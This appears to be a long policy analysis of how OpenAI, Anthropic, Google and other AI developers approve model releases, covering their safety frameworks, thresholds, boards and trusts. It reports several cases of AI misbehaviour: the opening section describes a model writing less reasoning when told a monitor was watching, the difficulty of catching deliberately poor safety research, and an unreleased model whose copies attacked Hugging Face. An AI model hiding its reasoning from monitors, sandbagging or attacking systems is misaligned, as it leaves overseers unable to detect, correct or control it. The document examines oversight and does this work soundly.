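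Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had responded to the July incident by relying more on monitoring its models' reasoning. Its most awkward disclosure was that this monitoring worked less well on Astra. AI models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's monitors check this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra had more control over what it wrote there. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write much less.

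OpenAI answers that monitoring is only a second layer of protection, and that it relies mainly on training models not to misbehave. It thinks monitors would catch most highly destructive actions from the actions alone, but subtler sabotage, such as deliberately poor safety research, would be harder to tell from an honest mistake. OpenAI also wrote that if later models continued the trend, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehavior. Not For Private Gain had reported a rumor that a new technique made Astra smarter and cheaper but harder to monitor. OpenAI said it was quite confident that architectural changes had not caused Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it did not know what had.

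On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a lack of failures in its tests does not show that Astra is reliable in other settings. The caution is correct and would have helped readers at launch. Still, nearly everything outsiders know about Astra's weaknesses comes from OpenAI's own publications.

### Did OpenAI follow its framework?

OpenAI has not published a clause-by-clause defense, so this section takes OpenAI's position from its announcements. Most of the objections come from Not For Private Gain, which published its review just before the release.

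| What the 2025 text says | OpenAI's account | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. | It paused work that did not meet its new rules and restarted the largest run once new requirements were in place. | Some work on Astra continued, and OpenAI has not published a Critical standard. |
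| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical. | It announced on August 18 that it would revise the framework. | Astra reached Critical first. |
| Safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk during development as well as at release. | It added stronger isolation, encryption, monitoring and a set of tests that a model must pass before internal use. | OpenAI improvised these measures when it needed them. |
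| OpenAI will review the framework, and potentially update it, at least once a year. | In May 2026 it called the framework the foundation of its approach. | The text was 17 months old and described a corporate structure that no longer existed. |

Read literally, the first clause covers all development, so OpenAI would have had to stop work on Astra by September 1 at the latest, and arguably on August 7, until it had a Critical standard. On that reading, OpenAI broke its promise, because by its own account some Astra training and testing met the new security rules and continued in August, and the run it restarted on August 28 was for future versions of the same model.

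OpenAI could reasonably reply that the clause requires it to specify a standard, not to publish one. If the requirements in place on August 28 amounted to a Critical standard, the duty to halt ended before OpenAI made its formal finding. A complete halt could also have been counterproductive, because staff needed to run Astra to find out whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, which fits this explanation.

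Nobody outside the company can check this reply. A standard also gives less protection if the people writing it already know which model it will apply to and roughly when their employer hopes to launch it. In that sense, "improvised" is a serious criticism, even if each of the new safeguards was sensible. OpenAI could answer much of this criticism by publishing the requirements as they stood on August 28.

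The second clause is simpler because the update clearly did not come in time. "We expect" is a forecast, not quite a promise, but the 2025 text contained no Critical safeguards, and the expected update would have been the obvious place to add them.

Astra also may not have been the first model to reach Critical. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. In July, OpenAI's unreleased research model did something close to this. OpenAI's August account of the incident gives no rating for the model, which the company deactivated and encrypted. The model may have fallen short of Critical, since many copies pooled their work and Hugging Face may not count as well-defended. But if it did qualify, the duty to halt began in July, and the two-week pause looks more like an attempt to fulfill that duty.

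Breaking the promise to halt would probably have few legal consequences for OpenAI. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is missing from the Frontier Governance Framework, the document that Californian law requires OpenAI to follow. The company also had commercial reasons to interpret the clause generously, and no outside body was responsible for challenging its interpretation. Given this, OpenAI slowed down more than a cynic would have predicted, holding back its largest run and accepting delays to its research.

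### The revision that has not appeared

On August 18 OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already under way. OpenAI had not published the new text by early December.

OpenAI had published some material that might go into a safety case. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to codify these practices. In November it announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page. Later that month it described safeguards for research, internal deployment and release. Under these safeguards, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, work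 stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

These are more concrete than anything in the 2025 text. But if OpenAI's next model reached Critical in biology or self-improvement, its staff would again have to decide what "halt" meant while they worked out the safeguards.

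### The dispute over the preparedness team

At the end of July, about a week before the Astra announcement, OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team that assessed catastrophic risks, according to Constantin's summary of a *Financial Times* report. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a public share offering, and apparently nobody lost their job.

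An OpenAI spokesperson replied on August 18, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

Despite the denial, OpenAI divides the work by subject among senior staff in both accounts. The accounts differ on whether this still counts as a team, which is partly a matter of labels. The arrangement could work well, since an expert on pathogens may have little to add to a test of hacking ability. But somebody also has to notice problems that span several subjects, such as a model that is good at hacking and hard to monitor. Under the framework, that is a job for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which depends on reports from staff.

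The reorganization did not violate the framework, which does not require a separate preparedness team, but it was poorly timed. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was therefore changing who was responsible for these assessments while making its most difficult one yet. There is no evidence that this affected Astra's rating, and the Critical finding suggests that staff could still report bad news.

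### What the Safety and Security Committee did

OpenAI described the role of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in the Hugging Face inquiry in several ways. On July 21 it said it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and their effects. Three days later, a spokesperson said the review had the committee's "oversight", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On July 28 OpenAI wrote that it would discuss the completed review with the committee and the SAG.

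Those descriptions are compatible, but they suggest different amounts of influence. A committee that oversees an inquiry might choose the questions and the investigators, while one that only discusses the finished review can object to it but has less chance to shape it. OpenAI published its findings on August 26 without mentioning the committee, so it is unclear whether the directors saw them beforehand or asked for changes. Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behavior the same day.

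OpenAI has revealed even less about the committee's part in the Astra decisions. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* mentions the committee or the SAG. They say that "we" believe the safeguards are good enough, without naming the person who accepted the remaining risk. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May about a "final review" of models, which suggests that the committee reviewed Astra too. But given the date of his testimony, neither of the two formal delays he described can have been part of the Astra slowdown. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee asked for more time in August, voted on the release, or was content to be told about it.

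The decision to restart the large training run on August 28 is just as obscure, and it may have been the more important of the two. OpenAI hosts Astra and can withdraw it, whereas the restarted run was meant to produce a more capable model, on systems that OpenAI had only just finished securing. The committee had grounds to ask for a say in the restart.

If it did, it had little help. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employed anyone to support its oversight of the company, and the committee's members are part-time directors. They would have had under four weeks to understand a possible Critical rating, new security rules and many test results from OpenAI's own staff. Paul Christiano, who had the expertise to interpret those results, did not announce that he was joining the committee until six days after the release.

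## How does Anthropic approve a model, and what say do its directors and trustees have?

At Anthropic, two people approve a release: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of applying the company's safety framework. The framework normally entitles directors and trustees only to hear about the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only when it justifies a risk largely by pointing to the risks that other developers' models already pose.

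These rules come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. It is the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth in 2026.

### Thresholds and safeguards

The policy has four capability thresholds. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks every leading developer should do.

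| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical or biological weapons.** A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them. | Keep safeguards at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025, including filters, vetted access for trusted users and security against theft. | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. |
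| **New chemical or biological weapons.** A model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. | Extend the same safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats. | Make the same case for well-funded attackers. |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely on a model so much, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier. | Report on its models' abilities and behavior, and on how it monitors them. | Make a strong case that models will not commit such sabotage. |
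| **Automated research.** Models can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI's own work. | Log and analyze all critical AI development, attempt ambitious security projects, and publish reports that outsiders review. | Make a strong case that no state, employee or model could use this ability to cause a catastrophe. |

Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do, but it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if they don't. Unlike OpenAI, it has no threshold for cyberattacks.

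The automated research threshold is the hardest to apply. Suppose in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before and gets three times as much out of each unit, so its effective scale grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9). A tool that makes every researcher twice as productive might fall well short of that. Since July, the definition has also excluded cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. A developer could therefore depend heavily on AI researchers and still be under the threshold if overall progress stayed steady and some human researchers remained necessary. Anthropic has redefined this threshold four times since adding it in 2024, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

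### Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model it has released and any internal-only model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. For each kind of threat, staff describe the evidence and the safeguards, estimate the risk that remains, and explain whether the benefits justify it. They must acknowledge a risk that is high in absolute terms, even if Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already cause.

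Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how staff build such an argument. They supported their conclusion that misaligned models posed little risk with several separate claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that monitoring would probably catch most harmful behavior. They also published a review of the argument written by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

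Anthropic can release a new model to customers without waiting for its next full Risk Report. If the model is much more capable, Anthropic must publish an analysis of its risks at the time of release. For a model used only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of finding that the model poses significantly greater risks. These rules make Anthropic explain itself fairly often, even between full reports.

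### What became of the promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The October 2024 version made the tests more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Neither version made the commitment depend on what competitors did.

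Anthropic gave up the unilateral promise in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

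The old policy had also become difficult to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic could easily have had to meet new requirements because of a finding that its own staff disputed.

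Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delaying development or release in two situations, both of which concern models past the automated research threshold:

1. Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

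In other situations, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing if that would make its models safer. Version 3.1 had already made clear that the company could pause whenever it thought it appropriate.

These conditions will seldom hold. Amodei has written that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will not often have clear evidence of a safe lead. The other condition fails if even one competitor is careless. If the race is close and one rival is reckless, the situation that worries people most, the policy does not require Anthropic to delay anything.

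Anthropic's argument is strongest against a long pause. If it stopped for two years, its competitors would almost certainly overtake it, and it would have much less influence on how the industry develops. The argument is weaker against a pause of a few weeks, which might be enough to repair a filter or secure a data center. The old promise was also most valuable when keeping it would hurt the company, because a company doesn't need a promise to do things that don't hurt it. If every developer reasons as Anthropic does, none will be the first to stop.

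Anthropic hopes to influence other developers by example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top": other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices partly because they lose recruits to it. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's "top" is "still woefully inadequate" and that by competing for the lead, the company also encourages others to go faster.

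Anthropic has sometimes loosened rules that it found hard to keep. In 2024 it admitted to four lapses, including finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged that none of them had made its models meaningfully less safe, which is believable. But it responded to the late tests by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

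### Who has which right

| Matter | Chief executive and RSO | Board | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Risk Report, and the plans for release or development that follow from it | Approve | Informed promptly afterwards | Informed promptly afterwards |
| A Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with other developers | Approve | Approves | Approves |
| A release between Risk Reports | The RSO approves | No stated role | Informed through regular briefings |
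| A change to the policy | Propose | Approves | Consulted |
| The choice of outside reviewers | No stated role | Consulted | Approves |
| An extra outside review | No stated role | No stated role | Can require one |
| Reports that staff have broken the policy | The RSO receives and deals with them | Informed every quarter, and promptly of serious cases | No stated role |

Suppose Anthropic had trained Heron, the imaginary model whose biology filter turns out to be faulty on the Friday before a Tuesday launch. Amodei and the RSO could launch on Tuesday anyway, and the policy would not require them to tell any director before then. The board could order a delay because it has authority over the whole company, but only if it heard about the flaw in time and a majority agreed. The trustees could not order a delay. They could demand an outside review, but reviewers have 30 days to comment, and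 the policy does not require Anthropic to delay the launch until they do.

The right to approve reports that rely on comparisons is much stronger. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause requires only a public acknowledgement, whereas Anthropic would need the consent of two bodies, one of which has no financial interest in the launch. However, the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the comparison plays "a major role" in the argument. The executives who approve the report would have a reason to conclude that the risk was low in absolute terms, since they could then go ahead without a vote.

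In an ordinary case, the RSO comes closest to providing a second opinion. But the RSO works for the company, and Jared Kaplan, who held the post in May 2025, is one of Anthropic's co-founders. The policy also has no rule for resolving disagreements between the RSO and the chief executive.

Other employees also provide a check. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report, and anyone on the staff can report a suspected breach anonymously. If a breach report concerns the RSO, at least one director must receive it. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Directors could learn of a problem like Heron's through these channels, but only if somebody decides to use them.

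### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, under safeguards it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had released all its earlier models under the weaker ASL-2. Anthropic had ruled out that those models could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could give such help.

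The new safeguards included filters that checked users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material, rewards for people who found ways around them, and tighter control over access to the model's weights. Anthropic described the step as precautionary and provisional. It released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2 on the same day.

Anthropic's policy required it to apply ASL-3 safeguards if it released Opus 4, although the company called the step precautionary. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, it had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards and confirm that the model didn't need stronger ones. Since 2024 the burden of proof had been on staff to show that a model was safely below a threshold. They could not show this for Opus 4, so Anthropic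 had to use ASL-3 or hold the model back. Management's discretion was limited to judging the evidence, but it could have judged the same results more leniently.

Anthropic also decided what ASL-3 required. Eight days before the release, it changed the policy so that the security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who set out to steal the model. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that amateurs were far more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a released model than by obtaining a stolen one. That is probably right for this threat. But Anthropic changed the standard just days before it first had to meet it, so outsiders have little reason to treat the standard as fixed.

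The chief executive and the RSO made the decision. The policy at the time required them to share it with the board and the trustees before going ahead, while version 3.4 lets them share it later. No public record shows that either body voted on the release or asked for changes.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic went beyond its written rules in limiting the release of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to technology companies and other organizations that maintain important software. The program, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

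Management chose to restrict access to the model. The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic stated in the model's system card that the restriction did not come from the policy's requirements. There is no public record of a vote by directors or trustees here either, and the written rules gave them no particular role in deciding who should have access.

The decision is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up sales for safety when nothing forces it to. It could easily have released the model with a few extra filters and pointed out that no threshold applied. But because management imposed the restriction voluntarily, it was also free to lift it. By November, Anthropic was selling a later and stronger model to the general public as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong cybersecurity safeguards. That may well have been a sensible way to give most people the benefits. However,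 the policy has no criterion for when a model with dangerous hacking skills is ready for general release, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's safeguards had become good enough or its standards had changed.

Version 3.1 of the policy was in force when Anthropic made the decision. Version 3.2 replaced it on April 29 and gave the trustees their powers over outside reviews, along with regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards.

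### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2, with a system card dated November 9. In the card, it judged that the model had not met the automated research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains how both statements can be true. The card concerns one model, while the filing rests on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because a doubling of progress can meet the threshold whether Anthropic has observed it or only expects it.

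METR, an outside reviewer, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on November 5, 2026. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It had seen a private version of the August report and a good deal of unpublished data. Anthropic could redact confidential material from the review, but METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

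The difference of a few months matters less than it might seem, because crossing the threshold does not stop a release. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic is committed to seeking a full outside review whenever a heavily redacted Risk Report covers such models. Crossing can also trigger the two promises to delay, if the conditions about competitors are met. These consequences are uncertain, because they apply to a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has declared that its research program has crossed it without naming a model that has.

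Anthropic then slowed down voluntarily. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. No security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to improve later models. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

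None of this fits the policy's two conditions for a delay, so the delay appears to be another choice by management. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had predicted from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The six-week delay is modest, but it counts against that prediction because Anthropic did not wait for its competitors to agree to one. Neither news report mentions any involvement by directors or trustees. Anthropic may soon turn some of this practice into rules. Its October safety roadmap promised a policy on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

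### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

The trustees' main power is over who sits on the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds Class T stock, now a single share, which pays nothing and has no general vote but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. At first they could choose one of five directors, rising in stages to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They were also entitled to advance notice of some major board decisions. The trustees' directors now make up a majority of the board's authorized seats, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November stock market listing.

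Before the listing, the board had seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists who filled them that October. Ordinary shareholders had elected Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trustees had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The trustees' fourth seat was empty.

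The empty seat left three directors on each side, so the trustees' choices no longer had a majority. They could be outvoted, because the charter at that time let the chief executive break a tie. If the board had split that way over delaying a launch, Amodei would have cast the deciding vote on his own launch decision.

The Trust has five seats for trustees, and one was also empty in late October, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the Trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees choose new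 ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic put it when Fontaine joined.

If enough shareholders agree, they can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents this as a safeguard in case the experiment goes wrong, with larger majorities needed as the trustees gain power. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, shareholders had two ways to do this before November 2025, one of which required 75% of certain voting shares. The agreement governing the Trust was still private in October 2026, and loops found nothing in the company's charter at that time that would let shareholders override the trustees.

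The stock market listing gave the founders more power. A holding company owned by the seven co-founders now has a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and leaves public shareholders with at most 49.9%. The holding company also elects the directors whom the trustees don't choose. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The founders' share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, and he expects the trustees to run Anthropic after that.

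### Is the Trust a real check?

The trustees can replace most of the directors without owning any of the business, a power that hardly any outside body has at a company of this size. Those directors can dismiss Amodei or order him to delay a launch. Investors cannot vote the directors out for doing so, which matters more now that Anthropic has public shareholders. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale alongside it, and that Google and the chip company Broadcom were among the buyers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Those commitments put the company under constant pressure to release new products, so it helps that the trustees do not share in the profits.

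The Trust may also affect decisions in ways outsiders don't see. An executive who has to brief the trustees regularly will probably avoid plans that would be embarrassing to explain. The trustees also have the right to demand an outside review, which would give them information not written by management. OpenAI's directors badly needed such a source in 2022.

The trustees have very little say over any particular release. Their strongest power is to replace directors, who would then have to overrule or replace the chief executive. OpenAI's board tried to replace its chief executive in 2023, and it went badly even though the directors could act directly. Anthropic's founders could respond by asking employees to help them change the Trust. If Anthropic's staff backed Amodei as strongly as OpenAI's backed Altman, the trustees would probably lose.

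The choice of trustees raises doubts too. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members know about health charities, foreign policy, central banking and physics, but none is known for studying how AI systems fail. They could hire advisers or rely on outside reviewers, but they would have to recognize when to do so. Trustees can also go on to work for the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a law professor and former judge, became a trustee in January 2026, and Anthropic later announced that he had left the Trust to join the company. He may have been an independent trustee, but others might hesitate to annoy a company that could offer them a job.

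On balance, the Trust is a real check on who runs Anthropic in the long term, but it has little control over near-term releases. The trustees could change that fairly easily. They choose the directors who approve changes to the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and if there were four such directors and they all agreed, they could insist on being told about each major release beforehand. There is no public sign that they have asked for this. Version 3.4 of the policy came out when the Trust already had the right to elect a majority of the board, and it still lets executives inform the board after they have made a decision.

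## How do Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI approve models?

Managers approve releases at all five companies, and none of their safety frameworks gives a board committee a vote. The frameworks differ more in how clearly they identify the person who decides and how much they let a company excuse a risk by pointing to its rivals. METR lists all five companies among twelve developers with published frameworks. The table uses the 2026 texts for Google and Meta and the 2025 texts for the others.

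| Company and framework | What triggers extra safeguards | Who gives final approval | Board committee's stated role | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google:** *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1, April 2026 | A model reaches a set level of ability in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research or evading oversight. | An unnamed "governance function"; Google says elsewhere that a Google DeepMind forum approves models. | None | Model cards and longer safety reports |
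| **Meta:** *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* 2, April 2026 | A model poses high or critical risk in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity or loss of control. | The Chief AI Officer | None, though the full board oversees compliance in general | A preparedness report for each frontier release |
| **Microsoft:** *Frontier Governance Framework*, February 2025 | A model poses high or critical risk in weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy. | The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | None, though the framework mentions general board oversight | Abilities, test results and risk rating |
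| **Amazon:** *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, February 2025 | A model crosses a critical threshold in weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. | Senior leadership | None | Safety test information in model documentation |
| **xAI:** *Risk Management Framework*, August 2025 | A model exceeds set limits on answering dangerous questions or on lying. | Nobody named | None | Model cards |

### Google's critical capability levels

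Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around critical capability levels (CCLs). To set one, staff work out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identify the minimum abilities it would need. There are five:

- **Weapons:** the model helps people with low to medium resources use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enough to add to the expected harm "at severe scale".
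- **Cyberattacks:** the model gives that much help with high-impact attacks.
- **Manipulation:** the model can systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with harm on the same scale. Google calls this level exploratory.
- **Faster AI research:** the model has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past.
- **Automated AI research:** the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

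Google keeps manipulation as a category, whereas OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025.

Google staff test a new model before its first external release. They set an alert threshold a little below each critical capability level (CCL), because a model might otherwise cross the CCL between rounds of tests. Since April 2026, Google has also had two tracked capability levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. One is for weapons, and the other is for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that they could undermine human control.

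If Heron, the imaginary model that is good at biology, reached the tracked level for weapons, staff would have to add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. If it reached the CCL, they would also need a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Either way, Google would need internal approval before releasing it.

Google DeepMind's thresholds have become vaguer. The second version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of a substantial acceleration, and one of its cyber levels required a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack. The current text has neither number. The new wording is closer to what people fear, since a tenfold saving on a harmless attack doesn't matter much. But under the old wording, outsiders could at least have argued about whether progress had doubled. When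 Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, readers had no published figure to compare that finding with.

The second version also warned that Google might put a release or further development "on hold" if it lacked adequate safeguards. The current version has no such sentence. It still requires approval before an external release and before internal uses that could cause severe harm, such as automating AI research. It exempts further development from most of these conditions.

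Google can also take rivals' models into account. When staff assess the risk of misuse, they may consider whether a comparable public model has weaker safeguards, since Google's release would then probably add little risk. OpenAI must announce publicly when it relaxes its requirements for this reason, and Anthropic needs the consent of its board and trustees if the comparison plays a major role. Google DeepMind requires neither. The comparison is one of several factors in an internal judgment, so it could decide a close case without anyone outside the company knowing.

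### Who approves a model at Google

Google DeepMind's current framework assigns the approval decision to "the appropriate governance function" but does not identify that function. Its three-sentence governance section promises clearly defined responsibilities without defining them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by frontierrisk, welcomes the update overall but calls this section thin and objects that the framework relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

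Google's 2025 text was more specific. It named three internal councils that might approve a response when a model reached an alert threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Kent Walker, the company's chief legal officer, co-chairs the third, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the document Google's parent company sent shareholders before their annual meeting.

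According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Products that use the models, such as a new feature in Search, go through separate reviews. The report does not list the forum's members or explain how they settle disagreements.

The separate product reviews are an advantage, because a model can be safe in one product and harmful in another. But if the model reviewers assume each product team will add its own filters, and the product teams assume the model reviewers have dealt with the worst risks, both could miss a flaw like Heron's.

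Some members of Alphabet's board sit with senior managers on Google's AGI Futures Council. The council makes recommendations to senior management and the board on the long-term risks and opportunities of artificial general intelligence. It might discuss, for example, what Google should do about models that automate research. Google does not describe the council as reviewing or approving releases.

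The forum also belongs to the organization that builds the models. In August 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily management of Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis, who moved to a role focused on the future of AGI. Kavukcuoglu oversees the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake-up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (2026). So one executive is responsible both for finishing Gemini and for the unit whose forum decides whether it can be released. That is common among AI developers, but a reviewer who reports to somebody else would find it easier to refuse a release.

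### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. Critics accused the company of breaking promises to governments about publishing safety information. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google would not say, when asked directly, whether it had given the model to American or British government testers. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the magazine that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market first and look into its safety later.

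Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after the model's launch. An AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*.

Google said the first version was experimental and that it would publish a model card once the model became generally available. A developer can reasonably want feedback before finishing a product, but the public was already using the model, and people can do as much harm with an experimental version as with a finished one.

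Google's release criteria made the same distinction. Under the 2025 framework, a safety case needed approval only before "general availability", which meant public use intended for production, without significant restrictions on users. Google could have postponed both the approval and the card by calling a public launch experimental. There is no evidence that Google skipped its safety tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but outsiders could not check without the card.

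The 2026 framework mostly closes this gap. It requires approval before any external release of a model that has reached one of the framework's levels, whatever Google calls the launch. Staff may skip the full set of tests for a small private release, such as to a few trusted testers, if the unnamed governance function accepts the risk.

Google made more use of limited access with its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon. On September 30, 2026, it announced that only a limited group would get the model for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The safety report, published in October, has chapters on each kind of severe risk, on attempts to defeat the safeguards, and on tests by outside organizations. That is far more than the public got with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google again gave the model to its first outside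 users before it published the report.

### When Meta would stop developing a model

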